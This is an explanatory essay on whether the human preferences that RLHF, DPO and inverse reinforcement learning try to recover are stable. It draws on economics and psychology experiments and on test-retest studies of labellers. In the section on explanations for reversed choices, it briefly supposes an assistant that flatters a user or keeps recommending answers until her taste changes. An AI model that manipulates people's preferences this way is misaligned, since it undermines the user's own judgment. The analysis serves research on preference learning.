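# Fixed and changing human preferences in models learned from human data

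## What does a model trained on human choices assume about people?

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning that estimates what people want from what they choose, rate or do. Its methods rank posts in news feeds, recommend films and shape chatbots' answers. A preference here is a disposition to favour one option over another. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so each method needs a theory of how they turn into behaviour. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) note that these methods usually assume that people have fixed preferences and act on them nearly optimally, with occasional mistakes.

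Stationarity is the assumption that the process producing a person's choices stays the same while researchers collect the data and while the model is in use. This is false as a general description of people, who try things, lose interest in them and come to like what their friends or software recommend. It is less clear how much this matters. Some behavioural scientists doubt that people have stable preferences. Even if people do, their behaviour may not be enough to reveal them, and a system that learns from people may also be changing their preferences.

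### Revealed preference

The oldest of the methods, revealed preference theory, comes from economics, where Paul Samuelson introduced it in 1938. Its principle is that a shopper who buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another shows that she prefers the basket she bought (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019, *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*). Samuelson's weak axiom also requires her choices to be consistent, so if she shows a preference for basket x over basket y on one occasion, she must not show the opposite preference on another.

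Suppose that in January tea costs £1 a packet and coffee £2, and a shopper spends £10 on two packets of tea and four of coffee. She could have bought four of tea and two of coffee for £8, so her purchase counts as a preference for the basket with more coffee. By June the prices have swapped, and she spends £10 on four packets of tea and two of coffee, although her January basket would have cost £8. Her choices violate the weak axiom of revealed preference, so no single ranking of baskets can account for both purchases.

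However, the purchases are five months apart. The axiom assumes that both reflect one ranking, so the breach may mean that she shopped carelessly or that she came to like coffee less. In 1967 the economist Afriat extended the test to any finite list of purchases. He proved that one utility function (a rule that gives better baskets higher numbers) can explain the whole list if and only if the list contains no contradictory loop of this kind, of any length. Passing the test is weak evidence of fixed tastes, because a shopper who spends all of a growing income at constant prices can never fail it, however her tastes change.

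Economists can also use the test to measure change. In *Prices versus Preferences*, Adams, Blundell and colleagues (2013) compute the smallest variation in tastes that would make a consumer's purchases consistent. They apply the method to tobacco to estimate how much prices and tastes each contributed to changes in consumption. They can do this because they have price data, whereas most data sets of clicks and ratings record nothing comparable about the circumstances of each choice.

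### Inverse reinforcement learning

Roboticists usually want to know the aim behind a series of actions. They describe the situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) defines an MDP with four parts: the possible states of the world, the possible actions, the chance that a given action leads from one state to another, and a reward function, which gives each step a number. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

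*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates these terms with a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, and the actions are turning the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. "Heat when the room is below 70°F" is a policy. Reinforcement learning starts from the reward function and searches by trial and error for a policy that collects as much reward as possible.

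Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) runs the other way, from behaviour to reward function. A researcher watches somebody switch a heater on and off and works out which temperature she likes. Since people make mistakes, the researcher also needs a formula for error. The common choice is the Boltzmann formula, which *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies both to demonstrations and to other kinds of feedback:

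P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

Here P(c) is the chance that the person chooses option c, r(c) is the reward of that option, and the sum runs over all her options. The number β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random. If one of two options is better by one point, she takes it 73% of the time at β = 1 and more than 99% of the time at β = 5. A person who fits the formula is called Boltzmann-rational. She makes mistakes, but rarely large ones. For actions with later consequences, the formula uses the total reward she can expect after taking the action instead of r(c).

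Doubling every reward in the formula and halving β leaves all the predictions unchanged, so an observer who sees only choices cannot tell strong preferences from careful choosing. There are more serious limits on what even unlimited behaviour can reveal. Chan and colleagues give an everyday example in which the error model is wrong. A robot that sees you use one desk arrangement more often than others will conclude that you like it more, but that conclusion may be mistaken if you were trying out arrangements to see what works.

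### Comparisons between answers

Nobody knows how to write down a reward function for a good poem or a tactful reply. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead asks people which of two answers they prefer. Lambert describes three basic steps. First, developers train a language model to follow requests. They then collect human judgments on pairs of answers and use them to fit a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer. Finally, they adjust the language model until its answers score well on the reward model, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. For InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose methods ChatGPT adopted, OpenAI used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 in the final step.

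The link between judgments and scores is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

This is the Boltzmann formula with two options and β = 1. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scored answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2.2 points raises it to 90%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded judgments as probable as possible. The loss for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer the person chose, and training lowers the average loss over all comparisons.

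Direct preference optimization (DPO) dispenses with the separate reward model. Lambert's derivation starts from the last step of RLHF. For a given reward function r and a penalty of strength λ, mathematics supplies the best policy outright:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/λ) / Z(x)

In this expression π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y to prompt x, and Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

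r(x,y) = λ · log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + λ · log Z(x)

Two answers to the same prompt share the same Z(x), and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, so Z(x) cancels. Developers can therefore replace the scores with the language model's own probabilities and train on the comparisons directly. This procedure is simpler, but it makes the same assumptions about the person as the Bradley-Terry model.

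Neither RLHF nor DPO includes the date of a judgment in its formula. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, say that both methods leave the deployed model optimising against a "static snapshot" of preferences, because the signal does not update by itself after data collection. Developers of leading models run many rounds of training, so they can take new snapshots, but each round still treats all its judgments as if people had made them at the same moment.

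### Four assumptions that usually travel together

Anyone who uses any of these formulas to infer what a person wants must assume that the person has a preference, that it stays fixed, that her answer expresses it, and that the model recovers it. Each of these assumptions can be false even when the others are true.

The least examined assumption is that the preference exists. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), for example, begins its formal definition by assuming a "true implicit human reward function" behind the data. The entry on preferences in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some authors reject this assumption for overall preferences, which they think people construct when asked.

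According to Tomašev and colleagues, the assumption that preferences stay fixed (stationarity) can enter in two places. Developers may adopt one set of preferences as the target for everybody, or a personal assistant may take its current estimate of its user's preferences as the target. Lambert describes a smaller-scale version in data labelling. People who judge many examples in a row may shift their standards, while training treats their judgments as independent.

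People's choices may not reveal their preferences, even when those preferences are stable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Erna, a dinner guest who declines an apple because it is the last piece of fruit in the bowl. She would have taken the apple if there had also been an orange. She likes apples equally in both cases, and politeness accounts for the difference. Even when people judge sincerely, the researcher has to know what they are judging. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) draws on work that compared two accounts of how people judge short stretches of behaviour. People's labels followed regret, meaning how far the behaviour fell short of the best available, more closely than they followed the total reward collected. For example, a driver who starts close to the goal and dawdles may collect more reward than one who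 starts far away and drives well, but still get the worse label. A model that assumes labels reflect total reward would then misread them, even if the labellers' preferences never changed.

A model can infer a person's preferences incorrectly even when the data are sound. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* examines changes to a prompt or an answer that keep its meaning but reverse which of two answers the reward model scores higher. Such a reversal comes from the model and is not evidence that the people who supplied the labels changed their minds.

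### One hundred choices

If only stationarity fails, a person might pick A over B in 45 of her first 50 choices (90%) and in 5 of her last 50 (10%). Under the Bradley-Terry model, A's score minus B's is the logarithm of the odds that she picks A. This difference is log(0.9/0.1), or about +2.2, for the early choices and about −2.2 for the late ones.

In the pooled data, she picked A in 50 of 100 cases, so the odds are even and the fitted difference is 0. The model describes her as indifferent between A and B, though she never was. It predicts an even chance for every choice, when predicting A early and B late would have been right nine times in ten.

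The pooled difference is zero only if both periods contain the same number of choices. Suppose 80 of the choices came early and 20 late, with the same percentages as before. She would then have picked A 74 times, and the pooled difference would be about +1.0. A system using this score would keep serving her A even though she now chooses B nine times out of ten. More data from the early period would make the error worse.

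The problem is easy to detect if the data include dates, because the two separate scores make the observed sequence about 10¹⁶ times as probable as the single pooled score does. Without dates, this person's totals are indistinguishable from those of someone who tossed a coin a hundred times.

### Five explanations for the same reversal

Suppose A is a long answer from an AI assistant and B is a short one. Five different processes could have produced the hundred choices, so detecting a reversal does not explain it.

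Random error is the easiest explanation to dismiss, but only if the data include the date of each choice. Without dates, a person who prefers long answers but clicks carelessly enough will also split her choices evenly. Dates make independent slips a very unlikely explanation, since a coin would have to come up heads at least 45 times in the first 50 tosses, which has a chance of about two in a billion. Slips that come in a run remain possible, as the example in the table shows.

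| Process | How it could reverse the choices | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The two buttons change places halfway through and she goes on pressing the old one. | Shown her recent choices, she corrects them. |
| No preference | Length means nothing to her. She takes whatever is on the left, and the layout changes halfway through. | When the sides vary at random, her choices follow the side. Given the option, she says she has no preference. |
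| Learning | She wanted accuracy all along and discovers that the long answers contain more mistakes. | Similar people who hear about the mistakes at the outset choose short answers from the start. |
| Real change | She used to enjoy detail and now enjoys brevity, with the same facts in hand. | The reversal survives random placement, and her beliefs about the answers are the same at both dates. |
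| Influence by the system | The assistant keeps recommending short answers until she favours them. | In a randomised trial, users of a version that makes no recommendations reverse less often. |

Learning and a real change in preferences are the hardest to tell apart, because they can produce identical choices indefinitely. They differ in what the person believed, so the researcher has to ask her or vary what she knows. The distinction affects how a helpful system should treat her early choices. If she was learning, those choices were mistakes by her own standards, and the system should discount them. If her preferences changed, the choices were right when she made them, and whether they still deserve any weight is partly a moral question.

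Influence can overlap with the other processes because it concerns the cause of the reversal, while they concern the person's state. An assistant that truthfully points out the mistakes in long answers has caused her to learn, while one that flatters her for liking short answers may have changed her taste. Showing that the assistant caused the change requires a comparison group. Tomašev and colleagues cite a randomised experiment by Jakesch and others (2023) in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy issues. Random assignment supports the conclusion that the model caused the shift, but it does not show whether those people had learned something or simply gone along with the model.

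Real data sets seldom include this sort of evidence. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) studies people who score a game-playing agent in real time while it learns. It hypothesizes that evaluators reward the agent for trying early on and later expect it to pursue the goal. To test this, the researchers used an image-recognition model to group similar stretches of play, then compared their scores. Similar play received clearly inconsistent scores in Find Treasure and Hide and Seek, but the pattern was less obvious in Bowling. The researchers take this as support for shifting criteria. Careless scoring would also produce inconsistent scores, so a stronger test would show that scores for similar play moved in one direction over the session. Even if the criteria did shift, the evaluators' preferences may not have changed. Someone who wants a competent agent throughout may consistently praise effort in a beginner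 and withhold that praise later.

### Why researchers assume fixed preferences anyway

One advantage of assuming that preferences are fixed is that researchers can pool data. Suppose the person in the example had picked A 90% of the time throughout. Her hundred choices together would give an estimated score difference of 2.2, with a standard error of about 0.33. Splitting them into periods, to allow for a change that did not happen, would make the estimates less precise. The standard error would be about 0.47 in each of two periods, or about 1.05 in each of ten, which is too large to tell how strong the preference is. In practice the errors would usually be larger still, because most people supply far fewer than a hundred judgments on any one question.

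Assuming fixed preferences also makes the mathematics much easier. Chan and colleagues prove that if a person's choices are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, and the best option comes up most often, then a robot can help her by simply doing whatever she has chosen most often so far. Its expected total loss is finite even over an unlimited number of rounds. An ordinary MDP, whose reward function is fixed, likewise has a clear standard for the best policy. Carroll and colleagues extend it to a Dynamic Reward MDP, in which the person's reward function can change and the system can influence it. They show that the standard can then disappear, because there may be no policy that is best under every reward function the person could come to have.

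Fixed preferences also make success measurable. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses simulated people whose labels come from a known "ground-truth" reward function, so the researchers can test whether a method repairs a faulty reward function without wondering whether they have misunderstood the labellers. With real people, a poor score could mean either that the method failed or that their preferences changed.

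Treating preferences as fixed is probably a good approximation for many purposes. A labelling project may last a few weeks, and few people change their minds in that time about whether an answer should get the arithmetic right. Lambert, who stresses that human preferences drift constantly, still calls the Bradley-Terry model a useful approximation that often works well in RLHF. Assuming fixed preferences becomes harder to justify as the data span longer periods and as the system spends more time with the people it learns from. Carroll and colleagues point to a problem that better data would not solve. When a person's reward function can change, the usual objective, a sum of rewards over time, does not specify which version of the person should evaluate each step, so that depends on the details of the training technique.

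## Do people have stable preferences for a model to find?

A reward model can recover a person's preference only if the person has one. Economists and psychologists have disagreed for half a century about whether people have stable preferences. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker held that tastes are stable and that behaviour changes because circumstances do. Charles Plott, also an economist, thought that people have stable preferences but need practice to discover them. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic argued that people often construct a preference when they are asked for one.

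### Fixed tastes and changing circumstances

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, compare tastes to the Rocky Mountains, because both are the same for everybody and will still be there next year. When behaviour changes, they look for the cause in prices and incomes. They define prices broadly, so that a person's time, skill and knowledge all affect the prices she faces.

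Their main example is music. People who hear good music often come to want more of it, which looks like a change of taste. Stigler and Becker instead describe a listener's satisfaction with a function that never changes:

U = U(M, Z), where M = M(t, S)

M is the appreciation she gets from music, and Z is everything else she enjoys. Appreciation depends on t, the hours she spends listening, and on S, the musical skill she has built up through education and past listening. As her skill grows, she consumes more appreciation because each hour of listening yields more of it.

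Suppose a listener at first gets one unit of appreciation an hour and listens for 10 hours a month. Some years later, she gets two units an hour. If needing less time per unit leads her to want 30 units a month, she will listen for 15 hours. If she wants only 16, she will listen for 8 hours, fewer than before, although she gets more out of them. Past heroin use has the opposite effect, making each dose produce less euphoria. If a user's doses have lost half their effect and he cuts back from 10 units of euphoria to 8, he needs 16 doses instead of 10, even though he is getting less euphoria.

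Stigler and Becker extend the argument to advertising, which they think changes what consumers believe a product will do for them. They explain fashion by a constant desire for social distinction, which different clothes satisfy in different years. They argue that older people adapt less to a new environment than younger people do because they have fewer years to benefit from learning new skills.

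Stigler and Becker's thesis is a research strategy more than a finding. They concede that nobody can prove it directly, and they ask readers to judge it by how much it explains. It has some testable implications, such as their prediction that a tax will reduce consumption much more for beneficial addictions than for harmful ones. But economists can reconcile almost any behaviour with fixed tastes if they may always add another skill or belief to the model. The theory also offers little help to a system that observes only listening hours, since the system would infer a changing preference even if the taste for music appreciation never changed. And because Stigler and Becker count false beliefs as knowledge, a successful campaign of lies would not change tastes in their sense.

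### Discovering preferences through practice

Plott set out the discovered preference hypothesis in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, describes it as the hypothesis that everyone has coherent preferences but is open to various biases when facing unfamiliar tasks. On this view, people with enough incentive and experience make considered choices that reflect their underlying preferences. If so, early choices may be mistakes, and a researcher who wants to know what people prefer should wait until they have had some practice.

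Plott's view requires incomplete preferences to be what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "uniquely resolvable", meaning that there is exactly one way to complete them. Such preferences are usually incomplete because the person has not yet reflected or learned enough. If people's preferences are like this, each person should reach the same answer from any starting point. If people instead construct their preferences, the starting point may affect their answers however much they practice.

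The psychologist Daniel Kahneman objected to the hypothesis in a published comment that Sugden describes. He thought Plott treated rational choices as self-explanatory and used psychology only to explain mistakes. Kahneman compared this to a science of vision that studied illusions and took accurate sight for granted. People overestimate distances in fog because they use blur as a cue, and studying that error helps explain how they judge distances correctly in clear weather. In *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets*, Plott acknowledges that direct tests can reject the theory of rational behaviour, but says economists keep it because no alternative accomplishes as much.

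### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

The best-known evidence for constructed preferences comes from gambling experiments. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) gave students pairs of bets with roughly equal expected values. Each pair had a "P bet", with a high probability of a modest win, and a "$ bet", with a lower probability of a large win. One P bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The $ bet paired with it had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their expected values were $3.95 and $3.94.

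The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. Later they saw the bets one at a time and put a price on each. A person with a settled preference should put the higher price on the bet she chose, but many students who chose the P bet priced the $ bet higher.

| Experiment | Students | Task | Chose the P bet: priced the $ bet higher | Chose the $ bet: priced the P bet higher |
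|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 173 | Imaginary bets, selling prices | 83% | 6% |
| II | 66 | Imaginary bets, buying prices | 51% | 27% |
| III | 14 | Real bets, selling prices, three rounds of answers | 56% | 11% |

Carelessness alone cannot explain this pattern. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a model in which both answers come from one true preference, with random slips. Let p be the chance that a student truly prefers the P bet, r the chance of a slip in choosing, and s the chance of a slip in pricing. Then

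P(chooses P, prices $ higher) = p(1 − r)s + (1 − p)r(1 − s)

and similar expressions cover the other three combinations. When Lichtenstein and Slovic solved these equations for their data, p(1 − p) came out between 0.27 and 0.32 in the three experiments. No probability can satisfy this, because p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25. The closest the model can get is p = 0.5, and the two kinds of reversal should then be equally common, whatever the error rates. In the first experiment, 42.5% of all answers were reversals in the expected direction and 3.1% were reversals in the other.

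The students also felt strongly about their choices, and on a four-point scale, those who reversed rated their preferences just as strong as those who were consistent. Lichtenstein and Slovic think people price an attractive bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards, usually by too little. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, so the probabilities count for more. One student said he had looked at the odds when choosing but at the points when bidding.

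After the third experiment, the researchers tried to talk 11 students out of their reversals. Six gave way after a little persuasion. Three changed their answers only after seeing how they could become a "money pump". Suppose a student values the $ bet at 500 points and the P bet at 350, but would rather play the P bet. The experimenter sells him the $ bet for 500 points, swaps it for the P bet, and buys the P bet back for 350. The student has lost 150 points without playing either bet, and the experimenter can start again. The other two insisted that their original answers showed how they really felt.

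Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* found the same thing among patrons of a Las Vegas casino. In one pair of bets, each was worth nine chips on average, and the gamblers chose the two about equally often. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* reports that 87% of those who chose the P bet put a higher price on the $ bet.

Plott and David Grether, both economists, tried to make the effect disappear. They listed 13 possible flaws in the experiments and designed a study to deal with them, but the reversals persisted. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman later added choices between each bet and a fixed sum of money to find the source of the inconsistency. Circular choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, accounted for 10% of the reversals. In the other 90%, people's prices for a bet were inconsistent with their choices, most often because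 they asked more for the $ bet than their choices between it and cash implied it was worth to them.

Slovic describes the same problem outside gambling, in a study of two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When people chose between them, 67% took the programme that saved more lives. Other groups filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, and only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the one that saved more lives. A researcher who collects comparisons and a researcher who collects ratings could therefore learn different reward functions from the same people on the same day. The Boltzmann formula cannot represent this difference, because it gives each option one reward, however the researcher asks.

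### Answers from people with no opinion

Some people who answer survey questions may have no opinion at all. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that when the same people were asked the same political questions at different times, their answers on several issues were only weakly correlated. He concluded that many of them had no stable attitude to report. Their answers became known as non-attitudes.

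People sometimes answer survey questions on which they have no real opinion, and researchers call these answers non-attitudes. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that people give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. The distribution of answers shifts dramatically when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option. Non-attitudes also fail to predict what people do, and they do not correlate with the same people's views on related matters. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues suspect that some AI training data also records answers that don't reflect real preferences.

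A low correlation between interviews could mean that people are guessing, that they changed their minds, or that they misread the question. Suppose the public divides evenly on a yes-or-no question and answers correlate at 0.4 between two interviews. One explanation is that 40% of people have a fixed opinion and 60% guess. If so, answers at a third interview should still correlate at 0.4 with those at the first. If everybody instead has a real opinion and changes it at a steady rate, that correlation should fall to 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16.

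A third interview can therefore help to separate guessing from change, but not from error. If everybody has a fixed opinion but gives the wrong answer 18% of the time, the correlation between any two interviews is also 0.4, however far apart they are. More interviews would separate guessing from error, though few surveys ask anyone the same question ten times. After ten interviews, about 40% of the public that includes guessers would have given the same answer every time, compared with 13% of the public that makes mistakes.

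Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences, although the two overlap. Someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts may be weighing real considerations that come to mind only on some occasions. The researchers think her answers carry some information, unlike answers from someone with no view.

### Arbitrary prices in a sensible order

In all these studies, people's inconsistent answers showed that they lacked stable preferences. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003) that consistent answers can be misleading too. They presented 55 business students with six products, including wine, chocolates and a computer keyboard. For each product, students said whether they would buy it at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then gave the most they would pay. Their answers could cost them money,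 because a random device determined which of the two answers would decide whether they bought the product.

Students with numbers in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16, though the digits had nothing to do with its value. The digits affected the offers for all six products. But more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a trackball, and the better wine above the ordinary one. They seemed to know which product they preferred but not how much they would pay for it.

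The students may have been unsure what the products were like, so the researchers next used something people could sample in full before pricing it, an unpleasant noise played through headphones. They first asked some people whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. Then everyone named the smallest payment they would accept for noises of different lengths. On average, people who had first considered 50 cents asked for 60 cents, and those who had considered 10 cents asked for 40. Both groups wanted more for longer noises, as one would expect. The gap between the groups did not close over nine rounds.

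In another experiment, people heard three different noises, with a different price suggested before each. Some saw the prices rise from 10 to 90 cents, and others saw them fall from 90 to 10. Those who started at 90 cents asked for 63 cents for the last noise, even though the latest suggestion was 10 cents. Those who started at 10 cents asked for only 45, even though the latest suggestion was 90. If people had treated the suggestions as information, the order should have made no difference by the end. Ariely and colleagues conclude that people's first answer in a new domain is partly arbitrary and that they then keep later answers consistent with it.

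These were small experiments, mostly on students at one university, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. They still undermine the inference that consistent choices reveal underlying preferences. A shopper who remembers her earlier choices and sticks to them will pass the consistency tests of revealed preference theory, even if an irrelevant number determined her first choice.

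### Does practice reveal a preference or create one?

Under Plott's hypothesis, anomalies should fade as people gain experience, and some do. Slovic reports that two teams finally eliminated preference reversals in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. In the late 1990s and 2000s, Sugden and his collaborators tested the hypothesis on other violations of standard decision theory and found that these often persisted after repeated experience with real incentives.

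It is also unclear what people learn when anomalies fade. Someone who loses money whenever her answers conflict has good reason to make them agree, whether or not she has found out what she wants. The noise experiments are a better test, because people started from different numbers. In one version, people in groups of six to eight competed in auctions to be paid for listening. Bids within a group moved closer together over the rounds, as they should if a market helps people to discover values. But each group converged on its own price, which still depended on the arbitrary amount it had first considered. Groups that had started with $1 earned an average of 59 cents a noise, and groups that had started with 10 cents earned 8.

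Repetition can also have other effects. Chapman and Gneezy (2024) distinguish discovering a preference from acquiring a taste and from forming a habit, which can change a person's motivation without necessarily changing what she prefers. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) cite research on choice showing that people often come to value the option they chose more highly and the one they rejected less, particularly when their first preference was weak. So when a preference settles with experience, the person may have discovered it, or her own early choices may have helped produce it.

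Sometimes people can say which of their conflicting answers they stand by. In 2015, Kahneman gave Sugden an example from informal observations. People who first imagined losing a ticket often said they would not buy another, but then said they would still buy one if they had lost the same amount in cash. People who heard the questions in the opposite order said they would buy in both cases. Kahneman took this as a sign that they considered the answer about cash closer to what they really wanted. But when people discovered that they had answered differently depending on whether a problem described lives saved or lives lost, they were dumbfounded and could not say which answer was right. Sugden doubts that people have a "true self" whose preferences would settle such questions. Kahneman thought they often have one, but accepted that its preferences are incomplete.

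### Which preferences last

The laboratory evidence covers minutes or hours and mostly concerns unfamiliar tasks. Slovic himself limits the idea that people construct their preferences to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. Kanwal and Tran, who propose an approach to AI that accounts for changing preferences, review evidence over longer periods. They sort preferences into layers, from momentary wants through goals and personal commitments to abstract values.

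Momentary wants are the least stable. Hunger and arousal change how impatient people are and what risks they will take. Time alone can reverse a choice, as when someone plans to wait for a larger reward but takes the smaller one once it is available. Goals last longer than the actions that serve them. A person who wants to get fit may give up running for swimming, and a model that tracks only her running will record a change of preference even though her aim is the same.

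Values are more durable still, and people in different cultures organise them around similar dimensions, such as security, achievement and benevolence. But they are not fixed. In large international surveys, values differ between generations, and researchers link this to how economically secure people were. Adolescents care more about novelty and peer approval, and older people put more weight on close relationships. Personality traits also shift through adulthood, on average towards greater self-control.

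Studies that follow people for years can find both stability and change in the same data. If three people score 3, 5 and 7 for self-control at age 20 and 5, 7 and 9 at age 50, the correlation between the two ages is perfect, though everyone has changed. A high correlation is useful to a researcher who wants to know which of them has the most self-control, but it doesn't mean that a developer's system can keep treating a 50-year-old as she was at 20.

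The three theories fit different parts of this evidence. Stigler and Becker are most convincing about broad aims, which can stay the same while skills, beliefs and circumstances change how people pursue them. Plott's account suits things people try repeatedly and can judge for themselves, such as food or a commute, provided they would reach the same view from a different starting point. The construction account best explains the prices, ratings and opinions people give on matters they have seldom considered. Their answers may depend on the wording of the question or the last number they saw, and later consistency is poor evidence that they had a preference beforehand.

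A model is most likely to find something stable in people's broad values and in their simple comparisons between familiar things that clearly differ in quality. Neither is enough to work out everything a person wants. Knowing that someone prefers the better wine does not show what she would give up for it, and knowing that she values both honesty and kindness does not settle how an assistant should tell her that her novel is bad.

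## How consistent are the human judgments used to train AI systems?

A person with a firm preference may still answer the same question differently the second time. Test-retest agreement is the share of repeated questions on which a person gives the same answer both times. Nobody can calculate it for most AI training data because, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, the most widely used RLHF datasets rarely include two judgments of the same output by the same person. The evidence comes from a few studies that deliberately repeated questions and from datasets that happen to contain repeats.

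### What 68% agreement can mean

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) examined whether people like a chatbot to use what it remembers about them. Participants compared two answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to their personal memories and one without. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same answer as before in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%).

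It would be easy to conclude that people changed their minds about a third of the time. But suppose each person has a fixed preference and reports it correctly with probability p, making independent mistakes. Her two answers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If p is 0.8, agreement is 0.64 + 0.04, or exactly 68%. The observed rate therefore fits people who never change their minds and report their preference correctly four times out of five. As with the answers to Converse's survey questions, guessing or a real change of mind could give the same rate:

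| Process | What would produce 68% agreement | Effect of a longer gap |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Everyone has a fixed preference and reports it correctly 80% of the time. | None |
| No preference | On 36% of pairs people have a firm preference, and on the other 64% they guess. | None |
| Change | Everyone reports correctly, and 32% of preferences reverse within three days. | Agreement keeps falling |

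Learning, or influence by the chatbot, would show up as a change in people's preferences. If 32% of preferences really reversed every three days, agreement would fall to 56% after six days and would be close to chance within two weeks. Few people's taste in answers changes that fast, so most of the disagreement probably comes from errors and from people having no preference.

How a developer should handle inconsistent answers depends on their cause. If a person's answers vary because she makes mistakes, asking her five times and taking the majority answer would recover her preference 94% of the time. If she has no preference, asking again will not reveal one, and if her preference has changed, the majority answer may reflect her old one.

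People who had first called an answer "much better" chose it again in 74% of cases, compared with 59% for "slightly better". If the changed judgments were all errors, people reported strong preferences correctly about 85% of the time and weak ones about 71%. The Boltzmann formula also predicts fewer mistakes when the options are further apart. But the sample is so small that the difference could be chance, and the overall rate of repeated choices could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 79%. The formula also ignores ties. Participants could say that the answers were about the same, and anyone who did so the second time counted as disagreeing with their first choice.

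The formula also implies that a model that always predicted a person's true preference would match about 85% of their answers, if error explains the disagreement. This limit is higher than the test-retest rate of 73.9% because two answers can disagree when either one is wrong, whereas the model would miss only when the one answer it was predicting was wrong. The researchers' own reward model predicted 72.8% of the strong preferences, which they describe as approaching the test-retest rate.

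### Repeated choices between kidney patients

The largest of these studies, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list, child dependents, past violent crimes and the number of years of life a transplant would add. The design follows *On the Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler and colleagues, 2024), which had fewer than 50 participants in each experiment. Both studies found that people were less consistent on questions that divided opinion.

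Keswani and colleagues invited people to five sessions, about two days apart on average. Of the 1,410 who took part, 1,227 passed all the attention checks, and 404 of these completed at least three sessions. The results cover only those 404, who may be more careful than the typical person paid to label training data.

Each session contained 60 comparisons. Six of these appeared twice in every session, with the order of the features and the positions of the patients shuffled. In two of the six, seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and in another two, four features favoured each patient.

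On average, people departed from their own usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when nearly everything favoured one patient. These percentages cannot be compared directly with the 68% agreement in the memory study, because the measures differ. A person who gives her usual answer 80% of the time will agree with herself on only 68% of pairs of answers. Someone who answered six times by tossing a coin would depart from her most common answer only 34% of the time on average, so 20% is more than halfway from perfect consistency to guessing.

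People were less consistent when a choice was difficult for them, when they seemed to weigh more features, and when they took longer to decide. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the instability is more than random noise. However, a fixed preference with Boltzmann errors would also produce more reversals on close choices. The measures may also contribute to this pattern, because the researchers estimated difficulty and the number of features from each person's other answers. Careless answers make the estimated weights small and spread them across many features, so a careless participant would appear to find every choice difficult and to weigh many features.

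#### Evidence of change between sessions

The researchers also fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session and used it to predict that person's choices on 10,000 random pairs of patients. Two models of the same person agreed less when the sessions were further apart (correlation −0.12). The paper's text mistakenly calls this correlation positive, though the caption correctly describes a decline.

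This correlation is better evidence of change than the 6–20% figure. Sixty answers give only a rough estimate of how someone weighs eight features, so two models of the same person would differ even if she had not changed. But this error should be no larger after eight days than after two. The correlation is small, though, and does not show what changed.

Keswani and colleagues then divided people at the median on both measures, the stability of their answers and the stability of their models.

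| Answers to repeated questions | Models from different sessions | People | How they weighed the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on a few features, and on fewer over time |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Started with more features, then narrowed them down |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most features and kept changing their importance |

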